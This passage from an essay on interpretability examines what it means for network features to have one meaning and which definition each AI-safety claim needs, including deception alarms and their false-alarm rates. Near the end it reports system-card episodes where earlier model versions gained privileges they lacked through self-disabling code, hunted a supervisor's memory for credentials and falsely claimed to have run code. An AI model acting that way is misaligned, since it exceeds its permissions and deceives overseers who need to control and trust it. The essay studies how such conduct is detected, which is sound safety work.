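A long-standing objection, which Artiga traces to Fodor, is that a history of selection can't determine whether the frog's cells represent "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". All three were present whenever the frog's ancestors caught a meal, so any of them could explain why the cells spread. Bergman (2021) notes that simpler versions of teleosemantics tend to face this problem.

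Artiga divides the problem in two, using the example of neurons that guide dragonflies to their prey in about 95 per cent of attacks. The first part, the distality problem, is whether the neurons represent the insect or the pattern of light it casts on the eye. Millikan's theory can deal with this, because only the insect fed the dragonfly. The second part is which property of the insect the neurons represent. The insect was nutritious, small enough to catch and not poisonous. All of these properties helped make past hunts successful, and Millikan's theory doesn't clearly select one.

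Saying that the neurons mean all of these things at once would not solve the problem, because hardly any scientist would accept that content. The content would be definite, but Neander once remarked that a theory on which every mental state means "Today is Tuesday" would also give definite contents.

This objection matters less for counting meanings. "Fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" are rival descriptions of what was there when the frog gained a meal. The gain is the same whichever description is right, so the cell has one meaning. The cat-and-car neuron has more than one because its cats and cars appeared in different pictures and brought different gains.

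Uncertainty about the description still makes it unclear what counts as an error, as in the pellet example. Researchers who study networks have an advantage because they may be able to search the training data for cases that separate the candidate descriptions, such as cats with hidden faces or foxes with cat-like ears. If there are none, training could not have favoured one description over the other, and the unit's content may be indefinite to that extent.

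### A copy without a history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact duplicate of a person. This Swampman would behave like the original, but natural selection would have played no part in making him. As Landau and Keren explain, classical teleosemantics implies that his internal states have no content, which many people find hard to believe.

Shea replies that content is supposed to explain how a system succeeds in its environment. When Swampman first appears, he has not yet done anything, and it is unclear what would count as success for him. But he soon starts to learn from feedback and repeat what works, so his states can acquire contents without an evolutionary history. Landau and Keren suggest that this reply also allows the states of artificial networks to have contents, although these networks didn't evolve either.

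If a random number generator happened to produce InceptionV1's weights, the resulting network would be a closer parallel to Swampman than a copy of the weights file. The copy isn't a Swampman, because it has those weights as a result of the original's training. On a strictly historical view, unit 55 in the accidental network would have no meaning, although every intervention would have the same result as in InceptionV1. If someone then trained the accidental network on ImageNet, the same two gains would begin to hold its weights in place.

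In the forum discussion *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, one participant is willing to say that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because they look optimised to match the world. Another replies that this is no longer teleosemantics, because meaning no longer depends on history. We face the same choice about whether the meaning of a network's features depends on its training history. We can predict what a network will do from its present causal structure alone, which an accidental copy would share. But we need the training history to call one of its responses a mistake, because that history sets the standard for a correct response.

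### Functions that change

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a new objective. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that this makes it harder to say which task a model's states have the function of serving. It is also unclear whether a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt should count toward that function, since its weights don't change. People also select among whole models, because less successful ones soon fall out of use.

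Biological functions also change. Penguins' wings evolved from wings used for flying, but their function is now swimming, because swimming explains why selection has kept them in the recent past. We can likewise specify which stage of training a unit's function comes from. Suppose pre-training keeps a unit that detects insults because it helps predict angry replies. Fine-tuning might then keep it because it helps the model refuse abusive requests. The unit would have a new use but could still have the content "insult". If fine-tuning also made it respond to requests for dangerous chemicals, through different weights and with a different effect, it would gain a second meaning. If the effect were the same refusal, we would count a single broader meaning, perhaps "something to refuse".

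A researcher can test for such changes by measuring the gains before and after fine-tuning, using each stage's own data and loss. Weights that fine-tuning barely changed are a harder case, since that may be only because the new training was short.

### Latents that researchers made

An SAE latent raises a different difficulty because the language model's own training never selected it. SAE training selected it for helping to reconstruct a layer's activations, so on the usual definition that is its function.

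We can answer this by looking at the latent's direction in the language model. Training shaped the weights that earlier parts of the model use to write along that direction and the weights that later parts use to read from it. To apply the count, a researcher would remove what each earlier part adds along the direction, instead of setting a single weight to zero, and measure the loss as before. If removing the direction altogether never raises the loss, we have no reason to think the latent represents anything in the model.

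Mace's *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* discusses stricter requirements that Shea proposed in 2007 for identifying the vehicles in a network. Among other things, a vehicle should reflect how the network performs its task, and other networks trained on the same task should be able to share it. Many latents might fail the sharing requirement, since Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared fewer than half of their latents even when trained on the same model. But Mace doubts that finding the same vehicle twice proves it is real, because researchers first have to decide which differences to ignore. SAE researchers make such a decision when they choose how similar two latents must be to count as the same.

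### Harding's three conditions

Harding offers a way to test claims about content without first choosing between theories. A pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, if it meets three conditions:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

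To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a separate classifier that tries to read the property from the activations. If $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about property $Z$ before anyone looks at the activations $h$, and $\ell$ is the probe's average loss, the information $I(Z;h)$ satisfies

$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - \ell$$

When singular and plural subjects are equally common, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. If a probe has a loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences, the activations therefore carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the subject's number.

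A network may not use this information, so the next experiment removes it and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If it uses the information about number, removing that information should make the two words about equally likely. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that the model uses number, even if it made the predictions worse. The same activations may also carry other information, such as which words depend on which, so the researcher has to check that probes for other properties still give roughly the same readings after the removal.

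A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the activations and checking whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the cause, changing the activations until the probes label "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

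Not everyone thinks the condition about misrepresentation is necessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of its criteria. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) regards it as a test for theories of content, not as something that determines a state's content.

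The condition does help with counting meanings, though, because it helps distinguish a second meaning from a recurring mistake. If the cat-and-car neuron meant only "cat", its firing on cars would be an error, and lowering its activation on pictures of cars should generally improve the network's labels. If the labels get worse, the firing was probably not an error.

Harding's conditions apply to one property at a time, and Harding stresses that one vehicle can have several contents. The cat-and-car neuron might meet the conditions for "cat", for "car front" and for "cat or car front". The experiments can rule out contents that the network doesn't use, but we still need a rule for grouping the ones that remain.

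### Concepts and whole propositions

Chalmers observes that most theories of content rely on information, use or both. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for these but often leaves their content partly indefinite. Researchers draw on information when they look at what activates a unit, and on use when they intervene on it.

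Researchers usually describe a unit's content with a single concept, such as "cat" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Chalmers argues that this isn't enough to understand what an AI system is doing, because concepts have to combine into propositions, which can be true or false. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

The honeybee's dance represents a whole proposition, that there is nectar at a certain place. A unit in an image classifier can do the same if its firing means "there is a cat in this picture". A latent for "Italy" in a language model is harder to interpret. It might represent the proposition that the text mentions Italy, or it might supply only the concept, as a word does in a sentence. The difference affects what counts as an error. If a text mentions Greg and Italy, and the model wrongly represents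 Greg as living there, the Italy latent may still have worked correctly.

Chalmers thinks an SAE cannot have a separate latent for every proposition, so researchers also need to find out how a model combines concepts. Feng and colleagues, for example, use some probes to find the names and countries in a text, and another to identify which name the model has bound to which country. Together, the probes can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only of the kinds the researchers have prepared for.

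Even a proposition leaves out the system's attitude toward it. A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have the goal of causing one. Chalmers notes that published work on SAEs doesn't make clear whether latents capture this difference. A researcher might be unable to tell a belief from a goal even if every latent involved had one meaning.

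## Which definition each kind of interpretability claim needs

Researchers draw different kinds of conclusion from features, and these don't all depend on the same notion of one meaning. Someone who wants an alarm for deception needs to know when a feature is active, while someone who wants to edit a model needs to know what else the edit will change. Five kinds of claim are common in work on AI safety:

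- The model represents X here.
- This feature can serve as an alarm for X.
- Changing this feature changes X and nothing else.
- This circuit explains the behaviour.
- We have listed the features, and none is dangerous.

Barez and colleagues propose a framework for evaluating claims about the inside of a model. It has five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match what happens when researchers intervene? |
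| Completeness | How much of a behaviour do the identified parts account for? |
| Stability | Do the findings survive a new random seed, new settings or a rewording of the input? |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific for the behaviour? |
| Human interpretability | Do the explanations help people to predict the model or repair it? |

They want researchers to report results on all five dimensions and to compare those results with baselines such as random directions. None of the dimensions measures how many meanings a feature has, so we still have to work out which definition of "one meaning" each claim needs.

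### The model represents X here

"Here" can mean a place in the network or a particular occasion. The claim that InceptionV1 represents cats in unit 55 can be true even though the unit also responds to cars, because one unit can represent several things. The unit only has to meet Harding's conditions of information, use and possible misrepresentation for the content "cat".

Suppose that unit 55 becomes active on a blurred photograph, and the researchers conclude that the network represents a cat in that photograph. This conclusion also requires ruling out other meanings, because a unit that means both "cat" and "car" might be representing a car. Many safety claims are of this kind. For example, a researcher might infer that a model represents deception in a reply because a feature labelled "deception" is active while the model writes it.

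The causal definition comes closest to what claims about representation need, since a state that the network never uses doesn't represent anything for the network. It still needs an account of content, because a unit with one causal role could represent either dogs or dog-like shapes. The other definitions can be met even when a claim about representation is false. For example, a model with shuffled weights had latents with very coherent inputs, such as the one for "span", and two contents can lie along separate directions that later layers ignore.

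Sometimes it is also unclear what X is. Williams and colleagues ask what counts as deception or lying, and whether current models have the mental states required for either. If lying requires an intention to mislead, a feature that is active on every false statement doesn't represent lying, even if it has only one meaning.

### This feature can serve as an alarm for X

A feature used as an alarm for X should be active when X is present and inactive otherwise. Here, having one meaning means responding to one coherent set of inputs, united by X. The feature's downstream effects don't matter, so a feature that later layers ignore could still be an excellent alarm.

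But a feature can match X closely and still give mostly false alarms if X is rare. Suppose a feature fires on 95 per cent of deceptive replies and 1 per cent of honest ones, and one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 replies we would expect:

| Kind of reply | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

The share of alarms that are right is

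$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} = \frac{95}{1{,}094} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9 per cent. If the researchers had tested the same feature on equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies, 99 per cent of its alarms would have been right. For half of the alarms to be right in ordinary use, the feature would have to fire on only about one honest reply in 1,050.

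Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Reading 1,094 replies to find 95 deceptive ones is much easier than reading all 100,000. But a system that blocked every flagged reply would mostly block honest ones. If a further check keeps 90 per cent of the deceptive replies that reach it and 5 per cent of the honest ones, about 86 deceptive and 50 honest replies remain, so 63 per cent of the remaining alarms are right. The improvement will be smaller if the check tends to make the same mistakes as the feature.

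Having one meaning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to be a good alarm. The 999 honest replies might all be about deception, such as summaries of fraud trials. The feature would then have one clear meaning, deception as a topic, but the alarm is supposed to detect replies that are themselves deceptive. A feature that responds to both deception and Korean text has two meanings, but it would work well as an alarm in a product that never handles Korean.

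Barez and colleagues don't list a false-alarm rate among their metrics, although they say that other metrics may suit particular cases. For an alarm, this rate is the most important figure, and researchers should measure it on the kind of text the alarm will be used on. They should measure the detection rate on such text too, because a feature that fires on 95 per cent of the lies that researchers told a model to write may miss more of the lies that the model writes unprompted.

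### Changing this feature changes X and nothing else

Developers might want to make a model less deceptive without affecting its other abilities. Whether they can do this by changing a feature depends on the feature's causal role. Barez and colleagues offer a measure that they call specificity. Unlike the specificity that Bricken and colleagues measured, it concerns the effects of an intervention:

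$$\text{specificity}(S, B) = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

Here $S$ is the part of the model that the researcher changes and $B$ is the target behaviour. The effect $s(S,B)$ is the average change in a score for that behaviour. The sum covers the target and a set of control behaviours. If changing a feature alters the deception score by 30 points, the refusal score by 15 and the translation score by 5, its specificity for deception is 30/50, or 0.6.

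How much a high value shows depends on which controls were chosen. The formula can also miss side effects, because it averages the changes before taking the absolute value. If the intervention raised the refusal score by 20 points on half of the prompts and lowered it by 20 on the other half, the average would be zero, and the feature would seem to have no effect on refusals. Averaging the absolute values of the changes would avoid this.

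A feature can satisfy the other notions without supporting the claim. For example, Arad and colleagues' latent for "primary" had coherent inputs and an obvious description but was almost useless for steering. Having exactly one direction for each content doesn't guarantee a clean edit either. In the triangle of snow, violins and maps, moving the state one unit along the snow direction lowers the violin and map readings by half a unit each.

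Even a single causal role isn't enough if X is one of several behaviours that depend on the same variable. A model's vocabulary, topics and refusals might all depend on the variable "the user is a child". Changing that variable should change all three, but this wouldn't show that the feature had three meanings. A more reasonable claim is that an intervention changes X directly and changes other things only through X.

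### This circuit explains the behaviour

A circuit is a set of network parts and their connections that together produce some behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe one that continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a language model predicts C. In a small two-layer model, this is done by two kinds of attention head, which are parts that move information from one position in the text to another. The first kind writes information about each token into the next position, so the state at C records that B came just before it. At the second B, the other kind finds the position with this record and makes C more likely as the next token.

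To test a circuit, researchers replace activations with reference values, such as averages, and measure the model's score on the behaviour:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with the circuit replaced}}{\text{original score}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{score with everything else replaced}}{\text{original score}}$$

If a model normally scores 0.80, but scores 0.20 without the circuit and 0.60 with only the circuit, then the circuit's necessity (the fraction of the score lost without it) and sufficiency (the fraction kept with only it) are both 0.75. A circuit can also be sufficient without being very necessary, because networks often have several routes to the same output.

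Neither value depends on what the parts mean. A circuit made of polysemantic neurons could score well on both, and we would then know where the behaviour comes from but not how it works. To explain how it works, we have to say what each part contributes at each step, so each part needs one causal role *in that behaviour*. It can have other roles elsewhere, as may the Pythia latents that signal whether a subject is singular or plural.

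People also have to understand the explanation, so the notion of one human description matters here too. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much better people predict the model's behaviour when they have the explanation. Coherent inputs matter less, because the head that writes information about each token into the next position can do so in text on any subject.

An explanation based on a circuit can fail even when all four notions hold for every part of the circuit, because the circuit may leave something out. Barez and colleagues point out that parts of the network outside a circuit may handle unusual cases. Someone who builds a circuit from SAE latents should also check the dominant latents especially carefully, since a mistake about one of them distorts more of the explanation.

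### We have listed the features, and none is dangerous

*Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that researchers might one day list all of a model's features and check whether they are safe. Such a check would support a much stronger conclusion than testing can, because a test covers only the situations someone thought to try.

The plan requires the list to be complete. Zhang and Wang distinguish monosemanticity from completeness by matching features with contents. Monosemanticity means that no feature has two contents, and completeness means that every content has a feature. We can check monosemanticity one feature at a time because it is a property of individual features, whereas completeness is a property of the whole list.

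Suppose a model represents cooking, weather and sabotage. A researcher's list has two features, one that stands only for cooking and one that stands only for weather. Each feature has one meaning and neither is dangerous, but the model still represents sabotage.

The completeness dimension in the framework doesn't fill this gap, because it measures how much of a chosen behaviour the identified parts explain. One of its metrics, loss recovery, compares a model's loss when it runs on an SAE's reconstruction of a layer with its loss when the layer's activations are removed:

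$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{removed}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{removed}}}$$

Say the original loss is 3 and the loss without the layer is 8. The SAE is perfect except that it omits sabotage, which occurs in one text in a million and whose absence raises the loss on that text by 5. The average loss rises to 3.000005, and the loss recovery is

$$\frac{3.000005 - 8}{3 - 8} = 0.999999$$

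An almost perfect score is therefore possible even when the one content the researcher was looking for is missing. SAE training also provides little incentive to include that content, because training rewards the same kind of average accuracy.

Existing lists of features are incomplete. Paulo and Belrose found that changing only the random seed changes which latents an SAE learns, so a list from any one run leaves some out. Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE with 34 million latents in 2024 and still thought there might be orders of magnitude more features to find.

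Making the list longer isn't a simple fix. As Zhang and Wang explain, an SAE with too few latents has to omit or combine some contents, while one with too many will have latents that duplicate each other or do nothing. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study a related conflict in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. SAEs that reconstruct activations accurately with few features often fail to be monosemantic. The listing claim needs both an accurate account of the activations and features with single meanings, and improving one can worsen the other.

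Even a complete list of monosemantic features would not be enough. Harmless contents can combine into a dangerous proposition, as "kill" and "humans" do in Chalmers's example. A model may also do something without representing it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit knowledge. A chess program might always move its knights legally because of how its parts interact, although no state in it represents the rule. A language model might favour its developer's products in the same way, and no entry on the list would reveal it.

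The list would probably also contain alarming labels that don't prove the model is dangerous. Any model that can follow a crime novel presumably has some feature for deception. To find out whether such a feature is dangerous, researchers have to study what the model uses it for, and a list of labels doesn't include that information.

### The five claims compared

| Claim | What must be true | Notion that supplies it | Notions that can hold while the claim is false |
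|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents X here | The state carries information about X and the network uses it as such; if the claim is about one occasion, the state stands for X and not for another of its contents | One causal role, with an account of content | All four, since a unit with one causal role may stand for something other than X |
| This feature can serve as an alarm for X | The feature fires on most cases of X and on very few other inputs in actual use | One coherent set of inputs, with measured error rates | All four |
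| Changing this feature changes X and nothing else | An intervention changes X, and changes other things only through X | One causal role, on all the inputs where people will intervene | Inputs, description and direction; also causal role, if X is only one of several behaviours that depend on the feature |
| This circuit explains the behaviour | The parts produce the behaviour, and people can tell what each contributes | One causal role within the behaviour, and one description | All four, if the circuit leaves parts out |
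| We have listed the features, and none is dangerous | Each feature has one content, each content has a feature, and neither combinations nor tacit habits are dangerous | None; completeness is a separate requirement | All four |

### Two conclusions from a system card

AI companies publish system cards, which report how they tested a new model. The April 2026 system card for the language model Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic used SAE latents to investigate misbehaviour by earlier versions of the model. Some of Anthropic's conclusions depend on what those latents mean.

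In one episode, the model needed to edit files that it did not have permission to change. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. The model's comment in the code said this was to keep later comparisons of the files clean, an innocent reason that Anthropic accepts is technically plausible. But features labelled as strategic manipulation and as concealed or deceptive actions were active during the episode. From cases like this, the company concluded that the earlier versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where their text left this unclear.

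To support the labels, Anthropic shows the texts that most activate the features and the words the features make more likely. It also used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language, which produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details. Its account of the episode includes no interventions on the concealment features and no measure of how often they are active in honest sessions.

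This evidence concerns the features' inputs, their descriptions and the words they favour, but the conclusion is about what the model represented on one occasion. The code did remove traces of itself, so a feature for "code that removes its traces" would have been active whether the purpose was tidiness or deceit. Researchers could test the label by asking the model, in another session, for a temporary script that deletes itself. If the concealment features stayed inactive, the label would be much better supported.

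In another episode, the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a coding task. It searched the files and memory of the process that supervised it and tried to extract the credentials. A feature labelled "unsafe or risky code" was active at times, most strongly when the model suggested tools for reading the memory directly. Anthropic concluded that the model showed some awareness that its actions might be unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

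In this case, the company also intervened on the feature. Lowering its activation made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Raising it moderately also reduced the search for credentials, but because the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. This supports the conclusion better than a label alone, because it shows the feature can make the model cautious.

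The same result would be a problem for anyone who wanted to use the feature as a simple control. In some other settings, raising such features a little made misbehaviour more common, but raising them a lot led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that the features combine the idea of a forbidden action with a negative connotation. In support, it reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, though the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. The combination could be a single content, such as "risky code, which is bad", or two.

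By the standards of Barez and colleagues, the credentials episode has evidence of causal validity that the other episode lacks. Neither account includes evidence about stability, such as whether an SAE trained with another seed would have the same features, or about whether different people would give the features the same labels.

Anthropic also drew a conclusion from inactive features. Another earlier version of the model ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task in the results, although it had been told not to read those records. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the search was an accident. This inference requires sensitivity, because a feature might not activate in some cases of planned cheating. It also requires something like completeness, because the model might have represented its plan with a feature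 that nobody was monitoring.

The company also used features as alarms. It sampled transcripts from training and flagged those on which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent of a calibration set. That threshold would flag about one ordinary transcript in 100 for each feature, the same false-alarm rate as in the calculation above. An AI system then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying groups. These later stages are essential when the behaviour is rare. If one transcript in a million involved a cover-up, about one in 10,500 alarms from a feature with the rates in the calculation would be correct.

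In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again stated that a model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. Such conclusions affect how people judge a model's character, so it matters whether the feature labels behind them have passed tests beyond a check of their top examples.

### Can safety work do without monosemanticity?

Some safety work already uses methods in which no step requires a unit with one meaning. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes an investigation that used a natural language autoencoder, a model that takes in another model's whole activation at one token and writes a description of it. An AI investigator then looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. In one case, Mythos 5.1 told a user that one version of a game strategy had won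 "in my runs", although it had no tools for running code. The descriptions at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", and the transcript confirms that the claim was false.

Simpler methods can also be enough for alarms. A probe trained to detect lies can combine any number of polysemantic neurons, as long as its error rates are low. According to *The Story So Far*, a September 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, SAE-type methods generally did no better than simpler techniques on tasks such as lie detection. The evidence on steering is less settled. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) describes a dispute in which the AxBench paper reported that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, and a reply argued that SAEs can outperform the baselines.

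But researchers who stop looking for monosemantic units still have to interpret whatever they use instead. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI judge score transcripts for evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test. The judge gave 43 per cent of the transcripts a score of 6 or more out of 10, which meant that descriptions of the model's internal state connected this recognition to a concrete choice. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A high score implies that the awareness influenced a choice, but the evidence for this is the judge's reading of descriptions.

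Interventions would provide better evidence. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed three directions related to evaluation awareness and found modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as cooperation with misuse. To attribute the increases to evaluation awareness, though, we have to assume that suppressing these directions didn't also make the model less cautious in general. This amounts to claiming that the intervention changed evaluation awareness and nothing else, so we still have to ask whether the directions have a single causal role, even if nobody calls them monosemantic.

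Safety work therefore does not seem to need monosemanticity when it only has to raise an alarm or produce a lead that people can check in some other way. That claim is much less plausible for explanations and precise edits, where the conclusion depends on what each part does.

The opposite view is that one definition should govern every claim. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* favours a causal definition and argues that clearer criteria would improve how researchers report their results. At present, one team can call a latent monosemantic because its top examples look alike, and another team can rely on that label when it edits a model. With a single definition, the second team would know what the first had established.

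The drawback of a single definition is that people could use it to judge whether any feature is useful. A feature used as an alarm doesn't need a single causal role, and having one doesn't guarantee that it will work well as an alarm. Zhang and Wang propose five requirements for SAE features in general, including monosemanticity, completeness and a lack of duplicates, but duplicates don't make an alarm worse. They acknowledge that meeting all five wouldn't be enough for causal uses. Williams and colleagues think that different ways of dividing a network may suit controlling its outputs, understanding how it generalises and detecting deception.

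These views conflict less than they seem to. Researchers could reserve the word "monosemantic" for units with one causal role at a stated level of detail, and still use other units where the evidence supports the claim being made. In a system card, developers could report that a feature fires on 95 per cent of deceptive replies and 1 per cent of honest ones, name the dataset and describe what happened when researchers changed the feature, rather than calling it a monosemantic deception feature. Readers could then see that the feature might be useful for detecting deception, and whether anyone had tested it for other uses.
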